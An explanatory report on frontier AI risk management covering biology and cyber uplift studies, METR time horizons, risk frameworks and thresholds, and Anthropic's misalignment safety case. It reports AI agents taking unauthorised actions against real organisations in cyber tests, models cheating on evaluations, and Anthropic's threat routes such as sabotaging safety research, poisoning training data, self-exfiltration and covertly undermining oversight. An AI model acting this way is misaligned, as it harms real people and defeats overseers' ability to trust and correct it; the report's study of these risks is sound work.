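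Other experiments are more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. These tasks were done entirely on computers, which probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory trial. Models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

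AISI has published a similar finding about planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Writing a workable plan is an earlier step than carrying it out, so this doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* goes further and says AI systems have helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. That is harder to reconcile with the trial, which deserves more weight than a sentence in a press release because it has a published design and a control group.

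The earlier hands-on studies that Hong and colleagues cite can't settle the question because they had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular peptide.

Public evidence on chemical weapons is even thinner. The department's summary groups chemistry with biology and reports that models outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, but the virology results show that such tests may be a poor guide to what an untrained person can do in a lab.

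Even a large uplift would not lead directly to outbreaks, because an attacker must also obtain materials, avoid detection and release the pathogen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely. This is only opinion, but it is a reasonable guide to how much a single laboratory result should change estimates of that risk.

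### Cyberattacks

In computer security, a model can do the work itself because the work doesn't require physical action, and it can easily try an attack many times. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that AI might let less skilled people attack critical infrastructure, or let attackers disrupt several essential services at once.

AISI measures this with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May 2026 the best model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in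 three of ten.

That range was an easy target in important ways. AISI notes that its ranges at the time had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, and that they started with the attacker already inside the network. When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, first succeeded on The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems under those conditions.

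So AISI built harder ranges. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger protections and no deliberately planted route in, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

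This large jump shows how badly even specialists can predict what the next model will do. The result still needs careful reading. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human security team was watching, and that the network was smaller and tidier than most real ones. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials.

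Those conditions matter because a real attacker would have to get in, bypass the developer's safeguards, and avoid people trying to stop the attack. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, therefore cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the agency also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders in the test is fairly realistic for a small firm with old software and no security staff.

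AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may overstate the models' skill. But AISI believes the Zero Energy results understate what the models can do, and it didn't measure how much they might achieve with a skilled person directing them.

Any lead the most careful developers have may also be short. In July 2026 AISI compared leading closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The Decoder reports that on 70 individual cyber tasks, two leading open models performed about as well as closed models from four to five months earlier. The gap was wider on full simulated attacks, and AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps. If they do, abilities that a developer can restrict today could soon be available to anyone.

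### Long autonomous work

A model that works alone for a day may take hundreds of actions before anybody checks them, whereas the user of a model that only answers questions can check each answer before acting on it. This autonomy makes misuse cheaper, since an attacker needs fewer skilled people, and it gives a misaligned model more room to do damage. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

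The best-known measure of this ability is METR's *time horizon*. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times how long people take to do them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which may be minutes.

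A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours and b is 1 (chosen here to simplify the arithmetic), it has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person three hours, and a 99% chance on tasks that take about seven minutes.

METR's figures have risen fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's uncertainty range for the last figure was five to 66 hours.

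The range was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability stopped.

METR has since added longer tasks, and it published new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these results as evidence that progress is fast and getting harder to measure. A press article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

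The new set also includes tasks that require judgement, and the models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI tests. METR's staff scored the tests and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

A plausible reason for the split is that developers train models partly by rewarding success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but less well when success is vague or takes months to become clear.

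Critics doubt that the time horizon is a reliable guide to real work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR compared models with a small and unrepresentative group of people, on tasks that a computer could score and that involved no colleagues or rivals. Mistakes on these tasks also had less serious consequences than they often do in life. METR had acknowledged most of the differences between its tasks and ordinary work.

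The stronger evidence against a literal reading comes from inside the companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that models handled much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that models could handle at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

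The critics are probably right that a one-week horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for a week. That is less reassuring about cyberattacks than about office work, because a computer can often check whether an attacker's task succeeded, for example whether a program got into a system. However, mistakes in a real attack can alert the defenders, and few of METR's tasks include a similar consequence for mistakes.

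### AI research

If models can do AI research, they may speed up the development of every other dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum classes this as an autonomous risk, and worries that rapid self-improvement would leave too little time to deal with other dangers or write rules for them. In the extreme case, each generation of models would help build a better one faster than people could test them.

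Public evidence conflicts on whether this has begun. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In November, according to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The later finding may reflect newer models or a different way of measuring, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell.

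Naam reads OpenAI's internal figures on longer tasks as a reason to doubt rapid acceleration. He draws little on Anthropic because it has released less detailed data than OpenAI.

METR has tried to measure research ability from outside with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

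METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people might have gained about 4% for the same amount. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the agents were worth using only for small improvements. Newer models might do better, and contestants had already made the easiest gains in cutting the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

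AI could do a great deal of a company's work without speeding up its research much. If coding takes half of a project's time and a model learns to do all of it instantly, the project will take half as long, and further improvement at coding won't shorten it any more. People would still have to choose what to study and decide what the results mean, which takes the kind of judgement that models lacked in METR's recent tests.

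For risk management, it is better to track the overall pace of research. That pace is also the hardest to observe from outside, because the relevant experiments, staff time and failures are inside the companies.

### How developers choose what to track

The four areas above don't exhaust what could go wrong, and each developer decides which risks get formal tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria for making that choice. A risk should be:

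- **plausible**, so that someone can describe how the ability would lead to harm;
- **measurable**, so that tests can follow the ability as it grows;
- **severe**;
- **net new**, meaning that people couldn't already do the same harm with other tools;
- **instantaneous or irremediable**, so that the damage comes at once or nobody can put it right.

A model that enables a novice to start an epidemic would clearly meet all five criteria. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has a second group, for research, of risks that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. This group includes long-range autonomy, models that deliberately underperform in tests, and nuclear and radiological risks.

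Four of the criteria closely match the features that the Frontier Model Forum looks for in a risk. The forum's list omits the other criterion, measurability. Requiring measurability makes sense for a system that depends on tests, but not knowing how to measure a risk doesn't make it smaller. Self-improvement is also a slightly awkward fit for OpenAI's tracked list, because there is so much disagreement about measuring it.

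Persuasion is the clearest example of a risk that the criteria exclude. It can work gradually, propaganda is far older than AI, and it is hard to trace a particular death or financial loss to a chatbot's influence on what people believe. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, in December 2023, with its own scale from low to critical, but removed it in April 2025.

The researcher Andrew Maynard uses this case to argue that companies create "orphan risks", which may matter a great deal to people and institutions but which nobody formally owns. For Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, he compared safety and compliance documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He found that a risk was more likely to remain in a company's own framework if it was measurable, severe and easy to audit, and if addressing it didn't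 put the company at too great a competitive disadvantage.

The severity threshold can be very high. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its later compliance document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths. An accident that killed 300 people would be well above the second threshold but far below the first.

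Persuasion came back in that compliance document in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation". Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime. In his view, the difference was that regulators had begun to influence the list.

The industry replies that a framework for catastrophic risks was never meant to cover every risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many developers have broader policies for other risks, and that the frameworks add scrutiny for the few that could be enormous and irreversible. OpenAI likewise moved persuasion out of its framework and handles it through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

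That is a good defence of keeping the list short, since a framework that treated every harm as a possible reason to stop development would soon become unworkable. But it doesn't fully address Maynard's complaint about what happens to risks removed from the list. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI published no threshold for persuasion and no commitment about what it would do if the problem got worse. Outsiders also lost the ability to track changes in the company's position by comparing successive public versions. The EU's code has now restored some formal attention to manipulation, but there may still be no one responsible for a risk that is on neither the code's short list nor a company's own.

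## How does the risk-management process run for a frontier model?

Once a developer has chosen which dangers to track, it needs a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Safety-critical industries broadly agree on one, which Ziosi and colleagues divide into five stages. In planning, an organisation decides what to assess and how much risk to accept. In identification, it lists what could go wrong, and in analysis, it estimates how likely and how severe each item is. In evaluation, it compares those estimates with the limit it set during planning. In mitigation, it reduces any risk that is too high. It then repeats the analysis and evaluation until the risk is acceptable or it abandons the product.

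Ziosi and colleagues looked for unsolved problems at each stage and sorted them into three classes. The first class reflects a lack of scientific consensus. For example, researchers don't yet know how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model permanently. The second arises where frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, as when developers set limits on what a model can do instead of on how much harm it may cause. The third is poor implementation. Under existing standards, developers should consider foreseeable misuse, but most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. More research would help with the first class but not much with the third, where companies mainly need a reason to follow the standards.

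### Planning

Mature industries start by setting a limit on acceptable risk. The American aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Under the usual principle, operators must reduce risks in between as far as is reasonably practicable.

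Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set a limit of this kind. Most developers use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. These thresholds are only a proxy for risk, because the harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and what other obstacles they face.

The boundaries of a frontier system are also hard to define. An aircraft maker knows which parts belong to its plane, but a company that trains another company's model further and builds it into a product is both a user and a producer of AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list such dependencies or to assign responsibility between the companies involved.

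### Identification

Chemical engineers often look for hazards with a method called a hazard and operability study. They take each part of a design and apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to it. For a cooling pipe, this gives deviations such as "no flow" and "more pressure". The engineers ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow, and record the results in a risk register.

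The method works best on a system with known parts and a clear intended behaviour, which a general-purpose model lacks. Past accidents are less useful than in aviation because AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports and tend to collect publicized events. Ziosi and colleagues also find that company frameworks cover a model's abilities and tendencies more than how people deploy it. Deployment can change the hazard, as when a model that can find software flaws also has access to a live network.

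Campos and colleagues propose that developers start with published catalogues of AI risks and leave a risk out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Testers would then probe the model without a preset list of harms, a practice called open-ended red teaming. This could reveal, for instance, that the model can take in very long documents. The developer might have assumed that the model could help with biological weapons only if it had learned the relevant facts in training. It would then have to redo its analysis, because a user could supply those facts by pasting in many scientific papers.

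### Analysis

Nuclear engineers use fault trees to work back from an accident to its possible causes, and event trees to work forward from a first failure to its possible results. If a pump fails once in 1,000 uses and its backup once in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 100,000 uses. A shared power supply could make joint failure much more likely.

AI developers have no comparable failure rates and rely mainly on capability tests, which measure what a model can do, not how likely harm is. Ziosi and colleagues add that small changes in wording can alter the scores, and that most tests examine a single model, although companies increasingly deploy several together.

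Researchers have begun to connect test scores to harm. They break a scenario into steps, such as a ransomware gang collecting email addresses, writing malicious code and sending convincing messages. They estimate how well the gang would do without AI, use test scores to estimate how much an AI model would help at each step, and then combine the results. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have applied this approach to nine models of cybersecurity risk, but consider the field immature.

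Established practice also calls for independent review, but in early AI audits the developer often chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of a bad result. Assessors who can see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, but giving them deeper access raises security concerns for the developer.

### Evaluation

The evaluation stage compares an estimate of the model's risk with a threshold. The EU's Code of Practice also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often lack this margin. Some frameworks treat crossing a threshold as a reason to stop, and others as a reason to add safeguards.

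Different kinds of risk are hard to add up. A model might carry a small risk of helping with a biological attack, a larger risk of helping with fraud, and some risk of discrimination. Some industries accept a new risk if they have achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. It is unclear whether such offsetting makes sense for harms this different, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that does well on all the others.

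Developers often use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, so a company that waits until just before public release to evaluate a model may already have taken some of the risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal use than about how they approve public release.

### Mitigation

ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks protective measures by reliability, with safe design first, then guards, then warnings, because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. For a pharmacy, for example, stocking a painkiller that can't cause a fatal overdose is better than locking up the morphine, which is better than printing a warning on the box.

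For a model, the closest equivalent to safe design is keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests this can work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering is also expensive and error-prone. "Unlearning" methods try to suppress a dangerous ability after training, but determined users can restore it with clever prompts or further training. Developers therefore depend heavily on guards and need to know how well those guards work.

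### Pairing a sign of danger with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues propose a way to connect the limit set during planning with later measurements. It starts with a risk tolerance, preferably expressed in numbers. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of dangerous requests it blocks.

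The developer sets thresholds for the risk indicator and the control indicator in pairs. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the paired threshold. Any two of the risk tolerance, the level of danger and the strength of the safeguard determine the third.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that people make 20 attempts a year to start an epidemic, that each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, and that each success kills 10,000 people:

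20 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths a year

With the help of a new model, the chance of success rises to 0.03% and the expected toll to 60 deaths a year. The model therefore adds 40. Suppose also that the developer's tolerance is 10 added deaths a year. A safeguard that removes 90% of the added deaths leaves 4, which is within the tolerance. One that removes only 50% leaves 20, which is outside it. The weakest safeguard that would do is:

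1 − (tolerance ÷ added deaths) = 1 − (10 ÷ 40) = 75%

The developer can repeat this calculation for different levels of danger. The test scores below and their link to the chance of success are also invented.

| Score on a troubleshooting test | Chance of success with the model | Added deaths a year | Weakest acceptable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.015% | 10 | none |
| 55% | 0.02% | 20 | removes 50% |
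| 70% | 0.03% | 40 | removes 75% |
| 85% | 0.06% | 100 | removes 90% |

Each row pairs a risk threshold with a control threshold. If the developer cannot build a safeguard that removes more than 75%, it should not release a model that scores much above 70%. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this situation, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks. A developer that cannot strengthen its safeguards can stay within its risk tolerance only by limiting the model's abilities.

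Filling in the second column is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts through a Delphi survey, in which participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Experts might judge, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Developers can do most of this work before the final training run, leaving only the measurements and the open-ended red teaming for the period when commercial pressure to release is likely to be strongest.

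The control indicator also has to reflect how the safeguard runs in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a lapse that lasted eleven months. In the invented example, a safeguard that removes 90% of the added deaths but is off for three months of the year removes only 67.5% on average. That would leave 13 added deaths, more than the tolerance allows.

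Someone must have the authority to act on such a result. Campos and colleagues propose that each risk have an owner, a named person responsible for managing it. The board would oversee senior managers' decisions about risk, and a separate audit function, protected from pressure from colleagues, could challenge those decisions. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until regulators do so, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

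### Whether such numbers should guide decisions

Modest errors in the inputs can change whether a safeguard passes. In the example, if there are 60 attempts a year instead of 20, the stronger safeguard fails because it leaves 12 added deaths. If there are only 8 attempts, the weaker safeguard passes because it leaves 8 added deaths.

The real evidence on biology is too uncertain to settle such a case. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found a multiplier of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If those multipliers applied to the invented attacks, the model would add 8 deaths a year, with a range from 5 fewer deaths than without the model to 32 more. The developer would need no safeguard at the central estimate, but at the upper end it would need one that removed about 69% of the added deaths. This range probably understates the uncertainty, because a whole attack is much harder than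 one laboratory task.

Experience would not quickly correct the estimate either. Sixty expected deaths a year in the example means one successful attack every 167 years on average, so a developer whose estimate was badly wrong could still see no attack for decades.

Campos and colleagues argue that a developer still makes a judgement about risk when it avoids numbers. By releasing a model, it accepts some level of risk. Its safeguards imply that level, but outsiders can't easily work it out. If the developer publishes an estimate, such as 20 attempts a year, critics can argue that it is too low, but a rating of "moderate" is hard to dispute.

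Ziosi and colleagues are more cautious about scores, which are easy to compare and add up but can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Harms such as discrimination are hard to quantify, and one risk may involve many scenarios that affect each other. A developer that wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose favourable inputs.

Developers can assess risk without reducing it to a single figure. Campos and colleagues accept that, for now, a developer might describe the harm in words and quantify only its probability, for example by setting a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The EU code allows scores, ranges and verbal ratings. Climate planners sometimes test each option against many plausible futures instead of one forecast, although Ziosi and colleagues note that this method remains largely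 untested for frontier AI.

That last approach is useful when the numbers are uncertain. It indicates how far the harm estimate can be off before the safeguard becomes inadequate, although it can't establish that the model is safe. In the example, the 90% safeguard would still be adequate if the added harm were up to two and a half times the estimate. If the estimate could be ten times too low, the developer would need a safeguard that removed 97.5% of the added harm.

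### Safety cases

A developer can also justify a decision with a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that reviewers can check separately. Some of these may involve numbers, but a safety case doesn't need a reliable estimate of deaths.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits frontier AI. Engineers developed it for mature systems with fairly well-understood hazards, and an argument can't address a danger nobody has thought of. A long, careful document may therefore inspire more confidence than it deserves.

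Anthropic's recent reports on misalignment are a detailed public example of this kind of argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot version in October, concluding that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased system called Model 2.

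Anthropic considers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions and make serious harm more likely later. The LessWrong forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* lists the eight routes that Anthropic considers. A model might do poor work on safety research or actively sabotage it. It might hide weaknesses in code, or corrupt the training data of future models, in ways that help a later misaligned model. It might copy itself to outside computers or run undetected on Anthropic's own. It might also undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

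Anthropic makes eight main claims about these dangers. Five concern three kinds of misalignment: the kind already seen in its models, severe misalignment that would appear in most situations, and severe misalignment that would appear only in particular situations.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (claim 2) | Likely (claim 5) |
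| Unknown, severe, in most situations | Very unlikely to exist (claim 3) | Somewhat likely (claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, in particular situations | Expected harm is low (claim 4) | Likely (claim 5) |

In each row, Anthropic argues first that the misalignment is rare or fairly harmless, and then that the company would probably stop it in time. The second argument is weakest where the misalignment would be widespread, so in those rows the overall argument depends mostly on the misalignment not existing.

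Much of this depends on claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Without that claim, a lack of visible misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence of alignment. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned before testing, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch 95% of misaligned models, a clean result reduces that chance to about 0.6%. If misaligned models hide well enough that the tests catch only 10% of them, a clean result reduces it only to about 9%.

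Anthropic supports claim 3 with four arguments, but they are not fully independent. One is that its earlier, similarly trained models showed no severe misalignment, which assumes that Anthropic would have noticed it. Another draws on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned and found the resulting behaviour easy to detect. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic had become less confident in that argument after OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

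Claim 5 depends partly on a misaligned model probably trying more than once, some attempts occurring where Anthropic was watching, and the company detecting at least one and then acting in time. Each of these four steps is plausible, but if each had a 90% chance given the ones before, all four would have only a 66% chance of happening. Anthropic also argues under claim 4 that current models aren't capable enough to get everything right that a catastrophe would require. This is reasonable, but the argument will weaken as models improve.

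Claims 7 and 8 cover what the other claims leave out. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered the important routes to harm, and claim 8 is that the risk from someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low. The LessWrong post calls both arguments unsatisfying. It says the case for claim 7 is essentially that Anthropic tried hard and these were the best routes it could think of. Ziosi and colleagues identify the same problem in safety cases generally, and more careful writing wouldn't solve it.

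### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated this risk very low in February 2026. In April, when assessing Claude Mythos Preview, it still called the overall risk very low but "higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

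The evidence was incomplete when the report came out. Ten days earlier, on 4 August, AISI had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a cyber test. The LessWrong post notes that Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts before publication, although they bear directly on claim 2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, states that these actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

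Changing the rating was the right response to new evidence, and readers can see from the argument's structure which claims the incidents weaken. Unauthorised actions bear on claim 2 even if the model did not try to hide them. Successful concealment would be much worse because it would undermine claim 1 and several others with it.

Outside reviewers have assessed parts of the report. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed its misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it required no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In the newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises METR as questioning the report's methodology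 but agreeing that the risk is low.

METR has also reviewed a separate part of Anthropic's reports, on the danger that models could automate research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's February edition had not adequately supported the conclusion that this risk was very low. For the August edition, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

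## How does a capability threshold work?

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards. The early warning threshold that Anthropic's July models may have crossed is one example.

Ability is only one basis for such a line. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four, and a pharmacy deciding which drugs to lock up would have similar options:

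- A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation spent on training. The pharmacy would lock up every drug above a certain price, on the rough assumption that expensive drugs are stronger.
- A *capability threshold* is something the model can do. The pharmacy would lock up every drug above a certain strength.
- A *risk threshold* is an estimated amount of harm, weighted by its probability. The pharmacy would estimate how many deaths a year each drug would cause on an open shelf, and lock up any that exceeded a limit.
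- An *outcome threshold* is a disaster that the developer won't accept, together with the scenarios that could lead to it. The pharmacy would lock up any drug that made a mass poisoning possible.

Risk thresholds most directly address the harm that everyone wants to limit, but the forum considers them very hard to apply to frontier AI because it has so little accident history. Lawmakers use compute, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Most developers use capability as a compromise, since it is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than compute is.

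A capability threshold does not account for the circumstances in which a model is used, even though the same model is more dangerous as a free download than behind account checks. Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes instead, but it still has to determine which abilities a scenario requires, such as PhD-level proficiency in biology. The two approaches may therefore lead to many of the same tests.

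### From a threat to a decision

A developer that sets a capability threshold promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches that level of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) shows the steps this involves for biological and chemical weapons risks.

OpenAI starts with a threat scenario in which terrorists with basic technical training use an AI model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The threshold is the ability that would make this significantly more likely. OpenAI tests for signs of that ability at five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. It runs automated tests first, and for each one it chooses beforehand an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have the ability. If the scores are inconclusive, OpenAI can commission slower work, such as a laboratory study or a review by outside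 experts.

Some developers build a safety margin into the threshold. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Google DeepMind sets a lower alert threshold, which a model should reach before the actual one. Suppose the danger starts at a score of 70%, scores rise by 5 points between rounds of testing, and better prompting might add another 10 points. The alert threshold should then be 55%.

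For this threat, OpenAI requires security controls during the model's development and, before release, protections against misuse. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on the safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model. Senior management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

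Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't determine whether a model can be released. The Frontier Model Forum separates the "enabling capability threshold", where a model could cause extreme harm without extra safeguards, from the test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place. The forum favors this structure partly because it lets a developer avoid paying for elaborate safeguards years too early or starting on them too late.

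### Deriving a threshold from a risk tolerance

In principle, a developer could calculate its threshold from its risk tolerance. The invented example in the previous section had 20 attempts a year to start an epidemic, 10,000 deaths for each success, and a tolerance of 10 added deaths a year. Without safeguards, the largest acceptable rise in the chance of success is:

tolerance ÷ (attempts × deaths per success) = 10 ÷ (20 × 10,000) = 0.00005

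Each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success without the model, so the developer needs safeguards once the model raises that chance by more than 0.005 percentage points, to above 0.015%.

A safeguard that prevents 90% of the added deaths raises the limit tenfold, to 0.05 percentage points. The same tolerance therefore sets two thresholds, one above which safeguards are necessary and a higher one above which the available safeguards are no longer enough.

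No experiment could measure the first line directly. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.01% to 0.015%, a trial would need about 780,000 people in each group, all trying to start an epidemic. Testers instead have to use harmless tasks that people complete more often and infer what the results mean for an attack.

That inference depends on how many parts of the attack the model helps with. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and the model helps equally with each. A relative improvement of about 8.4% at every step is enough to raise the overall chance of success by half, because 1.084^5 is about 1.5. If novices normally complete a step half the time, the developer would need to detect a rise from 50% to about 54%. That would take about 2,200 people in each group, nearly 30 times as many in total as Hong and colleagues recruited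 for their biology trial. If the model helps with only one of the five steps, the success rate at that step has to rise by half before the attack becomes too likely.

The developer would still have to convert laboratory success into a test score. The invented table simply assumed that a troubleshooting score of 40% matched the 0.015% line. Real evidence for such a match is weak, as the gap between models' high virology scores and the results of Hong and colleagues' trial suggests. Any score a developer writes into its rules is therefore an informed guess, and the developer should leave a wide margin.

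### How OpenAI and Anthropic word their thresholds

Companies describe most of their thresholds in words instead of probabilities. OpenAI has two levels. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
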